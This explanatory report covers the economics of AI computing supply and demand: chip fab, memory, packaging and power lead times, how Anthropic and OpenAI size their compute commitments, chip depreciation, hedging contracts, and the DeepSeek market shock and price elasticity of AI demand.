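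Uncertainty about algorithmic progress can widen the gap between supply and demand. Suppose customers want 10 times as much work from AI each year. If better methods cut the computing needed per task 5-fold a year, the total computing needed doubles annually. If they cut it only 3-fold, the total grows 3.3-fold annually. After three years, the total has grown 8-fold in the first case and 37-fold in the second. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by much more than these two rates do. Cheaper AI may also attract more use, so a factory owner can't assume that an efficiency gain will reduce orders.

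### Wafers, memory and packaging

AI chips are made in factories called fabs, which produce many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach high output. The total is five to seven years when it includes developing a new manufacturing process, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

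The last stage, from finished building to volume production, can take more than a year. Builders had finished TSMC's second Arizona fab by April 2026, but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). New processes also spread slowly. TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometre, entered high-volume production in late 2025 but brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) puts the share at 8% a quarter later.

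The existing fabs have little spare capacity. They ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026), and DigiTimes (2026) reported in June that lead times for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips had passed one year. TSMC doesn't usually expand a process once it has reached its planned capacity, but it is now adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, with production starting between 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which is quicker than building a fab but reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

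AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Reportedly Sees AI Chip Demand Outrunning Supply* (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October 2026 that this memory was still in short supply. *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investment newsletter Money Morning, says that the memory maker Micron has already sold much of its 2027 output and that the shortage could worsen into 2028. It gives no quantities, so Micron's own accounts would be better evidence. TSMC makes the bottom layer of some memory stacks with its 3-nanometre process, so memory also competes with processors for wafers.

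Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory into one unit. In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC has greatly increased the capacity of its main packaging method, CoWoS, every year and still can't meet demand, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 investment budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and related work.

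Wafers, packaging and memory have to be ready together. Suppose suppliers can provide wafers for 100,000 units, packaging for 90,000 and memory for 80,000. Manufacturers can finish only 80,000 units, and 20% more wafers would not raise that number. AMD is therefore trying to expand every part of its supply chain at once, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ talebi çip arzını aştı* (2026). A forecast based on TSMC's wafer capacity alone could greatly overestimate how many chips reach customers.

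### Servers, buildings and power

Installing finished chips in servers takes much less time. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of about half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips, and Nvidia says its largest cloud customers got Rubin systems running in about a month. But installation can't start until the chips and a building are available.

A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, though the range is wide. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre, which uses about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, planned for more than 1,500 megawatts, is expected to take four to five years. Developers build the largest sites in stages, so they can start using the first buildings while they construct the rest.

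Supplying power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch assumes two to three years because it expects strong demand from AI to remove some of the usual delays, but this assumption may be optimistic. A site also needs a grid connection and equipment such as transformers, which change the voltage of the supply. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* attributes delays to "long lead times" for new network infrastructure, but doesn't give a typical figure.

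People in the industry disagree about whether power or chips are the main constraint. According to Statementdog's translated summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the large cloud companies had planned their power five to six years earlier and were now waiting mainly for TSMC's wafers. Gairola reports in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Addresses AI Infrastructure Bottleneck Fears* that AMD likewise says it knows which data centres will receive its chips through 2027. But Britain's energy regulator calls the time needed to get power a significant constraint worldwide. Both accounts could be right if the companies that arranged power early are short of chips and newer developers are short of power.

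### Why suppliers build cautiously

TSMC plans its capacity partly from its customers' forecasts. Wei says he believes that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each expect to win half the market, their combined forecasts are 50% too high, even if each has good reasons for its own. TSMC therefore also makes its own estimate of demand and checks whether its customers' data centres are on schedule, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

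Companies in the supply chain have also underestimated demand. In May 2026, Lee and Blanchard of Reuters quoted Su as saying that overall market demand for central processors was significantly higher than "any of us predicted a year ago". She has also blamed tight supply on a market that outgrew forecasts made only three to six months earlier, according to heise online's *Even AMD and Intel underestimated the AI boom*. In April, TSMC expected its 2026 sales to grow by more than 30%. It raised that forecast to slightly more than 40% in July and 44% in October. If companies can't forecast one year well, they are unlikely to do better over the four years that a fab may need.

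A supplier may choose to build too little even when it takes high forecasts seriously. Suppose the capacity to make one more chip costs $100 and brings in $150 if customers use it. The supplier gains $50 if demand is high enough and loses $100 if it isn't, so the investment makes sense only if the capacity is more than two-thirds likely to be needed. If twofold and threefold growth are equally likely, the supplier should build for twofold growth. That sensible decision will still leave it with a severe shortage half the time.

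Advance payments can change this. If the customer pays $50 of the price up front and can't get it back, the supplier's possible loss also falls to $50, and the supplier breaks even when there is a 50% chance that the customer will need the capacity. A payment is much better evidence of demand than a forecast, because a customer loses nothing if its forecast is wrong.

Memory makers recently saw how expensive it is to misjudge demand. Sales and prices slumped in 2023, and SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes much of the high-bandwidth memory for AI, reported an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won. Memory is now in short supply, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand, but after that slump they have reason not to assume the shortage will last.

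TSMC is also spending more while preparing for a possible drop in demand. In July, it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept the higher range in October. TSMC said it was planning prudently for 2027 because higher component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer markets. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that any slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers would quickly affect chip makers.

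How much TSMC will invest in 2027 is uncertain. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion, while the average forecast is $75 billion. These guesses about future spending don't measure the shortage. The use of existing fabs and the opening dates of new ones are better guides to supply.

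Suppliers and customers are responding by planning further ahead. In October 2026, Su told reporters that AMD was planning its supply three to five years ahead, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites Reuters. Dünya reports that AMD and its manufacturing partners used to plan one or two years ahead. Planning further ahead lets suppliers start long projects in time, but it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. From the same starting point, demand that triples every year would be 7.6 times as large after five years as demand that doubles every year.

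### Duplicate orders and Britain's grid queue

Shortages make orders a worse guide to demand. If a supplier fills only 60% of each order, a buyer who needs 600 chips can order 1,000. If every buyer does this, orders overstate demand by two-thirds. The supplier then fills a smaller share of each order, which encourages buyers to exaggerate even more.

Orders can also jump when customers order honestly. A company that needs 100 chips a month must have 600 on order when the lead time is six months, and 1,200 when it is a year. As the lead time lengthens, the supplier receives orders for 600 extra chips, although the customer's needs haven't changed. When the lead time shortens again, the customer can stop ordering for six months. A supplier that mistakes the extra orders for growing demand may finish a new factory just as orders fall.

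TSMC doesn't say how much it discounts its customers' forecasts, but Britain's queue for grid connections is better documented. The capacity in the queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts (GW) between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Roughly 315 data centre projects account for about 73 GW. Great Britain's electricity demand peaked at 45 GW in 2025. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Call for Input* (2026) says the surge exceeded even the most ambitious demand forecasts.

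Ofgem estimates that building all these data centres would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's yearly economic output. It considers a significant share of the projects speculative or unlikely to connect. Joining the queue costs very little, but a grid connection and planning permission make land much more valuable. Some developers apply for several sites in case one fails. Others never intend to build and can make a good return by selling only one or a few sites. Existing projects can also change purpose, and at least 9 GW of the data centre capacity in one part of the queue started out as battery projects.

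An earlier survey by NESO, which operates the electricity system, found a smaller figure of 50 GW of demand from about 140 data centres, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*. Of these, 71 projects with about 20 GW had a financial commitment and a final decision to invest. That 20 GW is a much better guide than 73 GW to what developers will build soon, though the other 30 GW may also include genuine projects, which often apply before they have secured funding.

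The inflated queue also makes viable projects wait longer, because grid companies use staff time to plan for projects that may never be built and reserve capacity for them that others need. The longer wait gives developers of viable projects more reason to apply early and at several sites.

Ofgem proposes to break this cycle by making it expensive to abandon a place in the queue. Developers of data centres above 40 megawatts would have to guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 for each megawatt they request. They would get the guarantee back when the site receives power and lose it if they give up their place. A developer who requested 100 megawatts at each of five sites but built only one would lose between £95 million and £285 million. Developers would also have to prove that they have a credible customer and have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times.

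The fee should discourage duplicate requests, but it could also deter small companies that have genuine projects but little money. Ofgem plans to decide on the details later in 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how much the fee would shorten the queue.

### Do larger projects slow the growth of computing?

Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of computing as projects get larger. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. A project costing several billion dollars needs a new data centre, and one costing tens of billions may also need a new power plant and upgraded chip plants. At about $300 billion, the industry has to build new chip plants. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time.

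Epoch also expects investors to proceed in stages. Increasing computing a thousandfold at once would be ruinous if the resulting AI didn't earn enough, so investors will probably pay for a smaller increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. If every stage is a tenfold increase and must finish before the next begins, computing grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year:

| Time to complete a tenfold increase | Yearly growth |
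|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 3.2-fold |
| 4 years | 1.8-fold |

In Epoch's main example, OpenAI has more than $15 billion worth of computing and increases it 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The argument depends on investors waiting for results before funding the next project. If a company instead starts a four-year project every year, it will get new capacity every year once the first is finished, so a longer lead time delays growth without slowing it. Epoch acknowledges that investors may find ways to judge returns before a project is complete. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch mainly uses a delay of one year per tenfold increase, but in its caveats it gives eight months and says that four months is plausible.

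There was no clear slowdown in 2025 or 2026. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, as it did in 2024. That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the essay, partly because the essay's figure is in dollars and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. TSMC expects its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 to be 58% higher than a year earlier, compared with 44% for the whole year, so its sales are still accelerating.

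Suppliers are also running more projects at once. TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs, according to Shanghai Metals Market, whereas it used to have four or five new fab buildings under construction at a time. In October 2026, it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan that should begin production in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, compared with Wei's usual three to five, so TSMC has either shortened the process or started preparing before the announcement. AMD says it sometimes invests in data centre infrastructure years before the chips for it are available. Early commitments like this would weaken Epoch's argument.

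But the shortage has reached the part of the supply chain that Epoch's essay predicted. Ofgem cites a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together invest about $650 billion in 2026. Epoch's $300 billion threshold is for a single company, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. All four companies depend on many of the same fabs, though, and their combined demand already requires new ones.

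It is too early to reject Epoch's forecast, because much of the capacity that opened in 2025 and 2026 came from earlier decisions. The fabs that TSMC is building now will be a better test of whether supply can keep up. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether there will be a dip before then. A dip in 2028 would come just as several of the new fabs were increasing their output, and the industry could go from a shortage to idle factories within a year or two.

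## How do AI companies decide how much computing to buy?

AI companies have to reserve computing one to two years before they know how much their customers will use. A company that reserves too little turns customers away, and one that reserves too much may go bankrupt. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but it grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter and less than fivefold in the third.

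### Amodei's purchasing problem

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years. Amodei had to choose how much computing the company would have at the end of 2027.

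| Yearly growth | Revenue at the end of 2026 | Revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 5-fold | $50 billion | $250 billion |

If Anthropic reserved $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue grew only fivefold, that revenue would fall $750 billion short of the bill in the first year. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. Because the contracts last for years, he counted the purchase as a $5 trillion commitment.

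Amodei is more confident about the technology than about sales. He expects AI that matches Nobel laureates within one to two years, but thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one to five. Patel objected that anyone who believed this forecast should buy far more computing, because such AI could do valuable research even without customers. Amodei answered that a company gains something by spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion, but not enough to justify the risk of bankruptcy if the technology arrives a year late. He said Anthropic had bought enough computing for strong growth, but not enough for another two years of tenfold annual growth.

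### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller compares the profit lost on each missing copy, c_s, with the loss on each unsold copy, c_o. The best order is the smallest quantity Q for which:

P(demand ≤ Q) ≥ c_s / (c_s + c_o)

Suppose an AI company pays $1 billion for each unit of computing and earns $3 billion from each unit that customers use. Each unit it is short costs it $2 billion in lost profit, and each unused unit costs it $1 billion. It should therefore buy enough to meet demand at least 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, of the time. It expects customers to want 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 units, all equally likely. Sixty units would be enough 60% of the time and 80 units 80% of the time, so it should buy 80.

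| Units bought | Average profit | Profit if customers want only 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $68 billion | $20 billion |
| 60 | $84 billion | $0 |
| 80 | $88 billion | −$20 billion |
| 100 | $80 billion | −$40 billion |

But if the company has only $10 billion in cash and can't borrow more, buying 80 units gives it a 20% chance of bankruptcy. Buying 60 removes that risk and lowers the average profit by only $4 billion. The smaller purchase is better if bankruptcy would destroy more than $20 billion of value on top of the loss itself, since a 20% chance of losing $20 billion costs $4 billion on average. A company that expects most of its profits in later years could easily lose more than that by going bankrupt.

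Limited liability has the opposite effect. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a company spending mainly borrowed money has a reason to gamble, at least until its lenders notice the risk.

### What happened to Anthropic in 2026

"We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," Amodei told developers in May, according to VentureBeat. Actual growth was 80-fold on an annualised basis, which means that revenue and usage roughly tripled in one quarter (3^4 = 81), while the plan allowed for growth of about 1.8-fold. After three months, demand was nearly 70% above the plan.

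Anthropic was already running short of computing in late 2025, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* in The Indian Express. The company limited free use and raised some prices. In April 2026, users of its programming tool Claude Code reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Fortune (2026) reports that the shortage pushed Anthropic into a partnership with Elon Musk, whose companies include a direct competitor.

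Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, so it also turned to smaller cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners. In July, it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It had first looked for large sites but later considered some as small as 50 megawatts because it could get them sooner.

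The table combines the largest commitments reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (The Indian Express, Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times). The Broadcom figure comes from a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public.

| Supplier | Commitment | Reported terms |
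|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google | $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Minimum spending from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Not reported |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Ends by 2036 |

Buying late may have been expensive. *Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (Kobie, 2026) reports a six-year contract for 460 megawatts, which works out to about $16 billion per gigawatt each year. In February, Amodei had put the usual cost at $10 billion to $15 billion. But one contract doesn't establish a trend, and the two figures may not cover the same equipment and services.

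Anthropic's commitments reached $895.4 billion by November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the $67.8 billion in revenue the company would make in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in its share sale, so it can survive a bad year. The greater risk is in later years, when most of the remaining $826 billion falls due.

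Accounts of the prospectus differ on how much of this Anthropic could avoid paying. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says Anthropic owes at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions, while The Indian Express describes the full $895.4 billion as largely impossible to back out of. Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dina, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

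Growth has already become less predictable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Sustained for a full year, those rates would multiply revenue by 36 and 4.7. Amodei had said in February that a company that bought enough computing for tenfold growth would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold, and six months later Anthropic's growth had slowed to about that rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames stronger competing models and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage of computing could also have held back sales, so the slowdown may not be due to demand alone.

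### OpenAI's larger commitments

In 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts of computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*. Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 gigawatts at the time. At Amodei's figure of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 30 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year once all of it was running. The Decoder says much about OpenAI's deals remains unclear, so the announced total may not be a firm obligation.

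In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained why the company had made computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He argued that having too little computing was both more likely and more damaging than having too much. He said OpenAI was already limiting its products for lack of capacity, its research needed more computing, and large projects took so long that it had to start early. He also suggested that OpenAI could sell computing to other companies.

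These reasons make sense under the newsvendor rule. If customers who leave during a shortage never come back, each missing unit costs the company more than the profit that unit would have earned in one year. If that cost rises from $2 billion to $5 billion in the example, the company should buy enough to meet demand 83% of the time, which means 100 units instead of 80. A surplus would also cost less if the company could sell its unused computing. But OpenAI would probably have the most to sell when demand for AI was weak everywhere and prices were low.

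Amodei said some competitors, which he didn't name, hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand their risks. He offered no evidence, and an outsider can't tell from the size of a purchase whether the buyer was careless or expected higher demand. The shortage in 2026 supports Altman's side so far. OpenAI ran short despite its larger plans, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports that the company scaled back its video generator Sora to free computing for its main products.

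The largest technology companies face less risk of bankruptcy because they can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $200 billion that year and Alphabet up to $185 billion, as Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

### How new chips and methods change the value of old equipment

Better chips reduce the value of computing that a company already owns or has reserved, because its competitors can buy the same performance for less. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, matching the performance of $30 billion worth of today's chips will cost about $20 billion after one year and $9 billion after three.

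Better algorithms can raise or lower a chip's value. Suppose a new method lets every chip, old or new, complete three times as many tasks per hour. If the price per task stays the same and customers buy all the extra tasks, an old chip brings in three times as much revenue. If they buy all the extra tasks but competition cuts the price per task to a fifth, the chip brings in 40% less than before. If customers want only twice as many tasks, the company needs a third less computing than before, but it still has to pay for everything it reserved.

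So far, demand seems to have grown fast enough to use up the savings. According to Broadband Breakfast, Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia argued at an industry conference in April 2026 that more efficient models weren't reducing the need for computing, because agents call a model many times for one task. Some improvements, such as methods that rely on 4-bit arithmetic, also favour new equipment.

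### How long do AI chips last?

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, and call each year's share depreciation. A company that buys chips for $30 billion and expects no resale value records a cost of $5 billion a year over six years, or $10 billion a year over three. If the chips bring in $8 billion a year after other costs, the company reports a $3 billion annual profit on the six-year schedule and a $2 billion annual loss on the three-year one, even though it paid the same amount for the chips.

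In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet depreciated servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that these periods are too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

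Chip makers and cloud companies reply that a chip doesn't become useless when a better one comes out. Owners can move it from training the newest models to running smaller ones. Nvidia said in the same month that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use.

Both sides can be right, because a chip can remain useful for years after it has earned most of its money. Suppose an owner rents out a chip for 8,000 hours a year at $2.00 an hour, and electricity and upkeep cost $0.30 an hour. If the rent falls in line with the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, the chip earns the following:

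| Year | Rent per hour | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $16,000 |
| 2 | $1.34 | $10,700 |
| 3 | $0.90 | $7,200 |
| 4 | $0.60 | $4,800 |
| 5 | $0.41 | $3,200 |
| 6 | $0.27 | $2,200 |

The owner should keep the chip running for five years, since the rent doesn't fall below the running cost until the sixth. But the first two years bring in 64% of the five-year revenue, so spreading the chip's purchase price evenly over five years would overstate its value in the middle of its life. An owner with limited electricity might replace it sooner with a more efficient chip.

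Rental prices in 2026 didn't follow this pattern. Broadband Breakfast reported in April that the cost of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in recent months. In the example, that would raise the yearly revenue from $16,000 to nearly $24,000. The increase is good evidence against a two- or three-year life while chips are scarce. It is only weak evidence for a six-year life, because rents depend on the shortage as well as the technology, and they could fall quickly if many new data centres open just as demand slows.

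Renting computing doesn't necessarily protect an AI company from this risk. If it signs a ten-year contract at a fixed price and the market price then falls, it keeps paying the old price while its competitors pay less. It avoids this only if the contract lets it cancel, renegotiate or move to newer chips.

### Leases, options and shared risk

The simplest hedge is a lease that the customer can cancel. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, under terms that SpaceX disclosed in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic was therefore firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion of the $45 billion headline price. Later additions will raise the cost to about $3.1 billion a month, so the same notice period would limit the commitment to about $9.3 billion.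 But SpaceX could also cancel, and it would have most reason to do so during a shortage, when it could charge another customer more.

A company can also buy in stages. In the newsvendor example, suppose it buys 60 units and pays $2 billion for the option to buy 20 more once it knows the demand. It uses the option in two cases out of five and earns an extra $40 billion each time. After the fee, its average profit rises from $84 billion to $98 billion, more than any fixed purchase would give, and the most it can lose on the option is the $2 billion fee. The option is valuable because the supplier has to keep the 20 units available, so suppliers are unlikely to sell it cheaply during a shortage.

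A practical version of this is to start by ordering the parts that take longest to arrive. Anthropic reportedly paid about $3.4 billion for commitments covering 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. That is about $2 billion per gigawatt, a fraction of the cost of a year's computing. If demand disappoints, Anthropic could try to sell the generators or leave them without chips to power.

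AI companies can reduce the cost of a wrong forecast by moving computing between customers and research. In Amodei's simplified model, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing and expects to use half of it to serve customers, who pay $3 for every $1 of computing they use.

| Revenue from customers | Computing used for customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
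| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

Amodei concludes that AI companies make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. Overestimating leaves a company with surplus computing, which researchers can use to develop better models but which doesn't bring in revenue this year. A company that underestimates demand profits now, but the shortage of computing could leave it with a worse model next year.

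Anthropic's results fit this pattern only loosely. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, when computing was scarce, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when growth slowed. But Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, so the loss must come from costs that the adjusted figure excludes. Those costs may have little to do with computing.

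Cloud providers and chip makers share some of the risk by investing in their customers. According to the investment site inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Six suppliers, including Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, also bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. This money makes bankruptcy less likely, but if Anthropic's revenue falls far short, its suppliers could lose both the value of their shares and the payments they expected.

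Suppliers pass some of the risk on to lenders and leasing companies. SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Dina reports that Broadcom sought $60 billion in debt to fund its chips. But if SpaceX's customers cancelled with 90 days' notice, SpaceX would probably still have to pay for the leased equipment.

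## Do investors, forecasters and other firms keep track of the pace?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss ever for any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors feared that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had found a way to build leading AI with far fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue grew 65% over the following year. Forecasters have also underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, although people who follow the field closely predicted some results for 2025 almost exactly.

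### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek let anyone download and use it, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models.

The training cost that alarmed investors comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it by counting the hours that its H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100, spent on the final training run and assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour.

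| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also covers only V3, not R1. If the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as one estimate suggests for OpenAI in 2024, the full computing cost would have been about $56 million.

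The number of chip hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from V3's size and the usual scaling rules that training should have taken about 2.5 million hours. V3 still needed little compute for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues.

*LLMs4All* instead compares V3 with GPT-4, which was 21 months older and cost an estimated $50 million to $100 million to train. If costs fell 4-fold a year, Amodei's rate, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $4 million to $9 million by December 2024. Like his comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this puts V3 roughly on trend.

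The $5.6 million figure for V3 had also been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so it can't have been the only news. R1 was new, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* attributes the sell-off to concerns about increased competition.

Demand for chips didn't fall. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, and its data centre revenue in the last quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware has since reported total quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Investors who sold because they expected chip orders to shrink within a year were wrong. But a share price also depends on profits in later years, so strong sales in 2025 don't show that the fear of competition was foolish.

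### When efficiency raises demand for chips

Economists disagree about whether more efficient AI needs fewer chips in total. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor e, so each task needs 1/e as much chip time, and sellers pass on the whole saving to their customers. The price of a task then also falls to 1/e. If demand has a price elasticity of s, customers buy e^s times as many tasks, and total chip use changes by:

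e^s × (1/e) = e^(s−1)

For a fourfold efficiency gain, this gives:

| Elasticity s | Tasks bought | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | Half as many |
| 1 | 4-fold | The same number |
| 1.5 | 8-fold | Twice as many |

If efficiency improves fourfold every year for three years, chip use falls to an eighth of today's level when s is 0.5 and rises eightfold when s is 1.5. A chip maker that knew the rate of algorithmic progress perfectly could still misjudge chip use by a factor of 64 if it had the wrong value for s.

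People call the case where s is above 1 the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, recounts William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that better steam engines made coal power cheaper and therefore more widely used.

The best measurement of s so far comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same model, so the researchers could measure how usage responded to daily changes in one host's price. They estimate an elasticity just above 1. However, some customers who respond to a discount switch from other hosts without using more AI overall, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. The paper concludes that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

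*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) compared different models on the same marketplace and found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, which implies an s of about 0.06. This is a poor estimate of how customers respond to a price cut, because expensive models are usually better, which attracts users. The study also found some signs of a Jevons effect, since developers used very cheap models for many more tasks. Both studies cover a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) put OpenRouter's share at just under 1%.

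Short-run estimates also miss products that developers will build only once AI is cheap enough. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) therefore divides the elasticity into people's increased use of existing products and developers' switch to agents that need more tokens per task. Estimates based on daily price changes can't capture much of the second part, because redesigning a product takes longer than a day.

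Chip sales could have grown this fast even if s is below 1, because the formula holds everything except price constant, and AI models have also become more capable. On OpenRouter, the median capability score of the models people used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Average prices per token stayed roughly flat, so customers used the efficiency gains to get better AI rather than to pay less. If s is 0.5, a fourfold efficiency gain halves chip use, but chip use still doubles if better models make customers want four times as many tasks at any given price. A chip maker has to forecast this shift in demand as well as s, and neither study estimates the shift.

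DeepSeek's experience also suggests that efficient developers still want more chips. Sanderson and colleagues quote its chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and that money was never the problem.

### How forecasts fared

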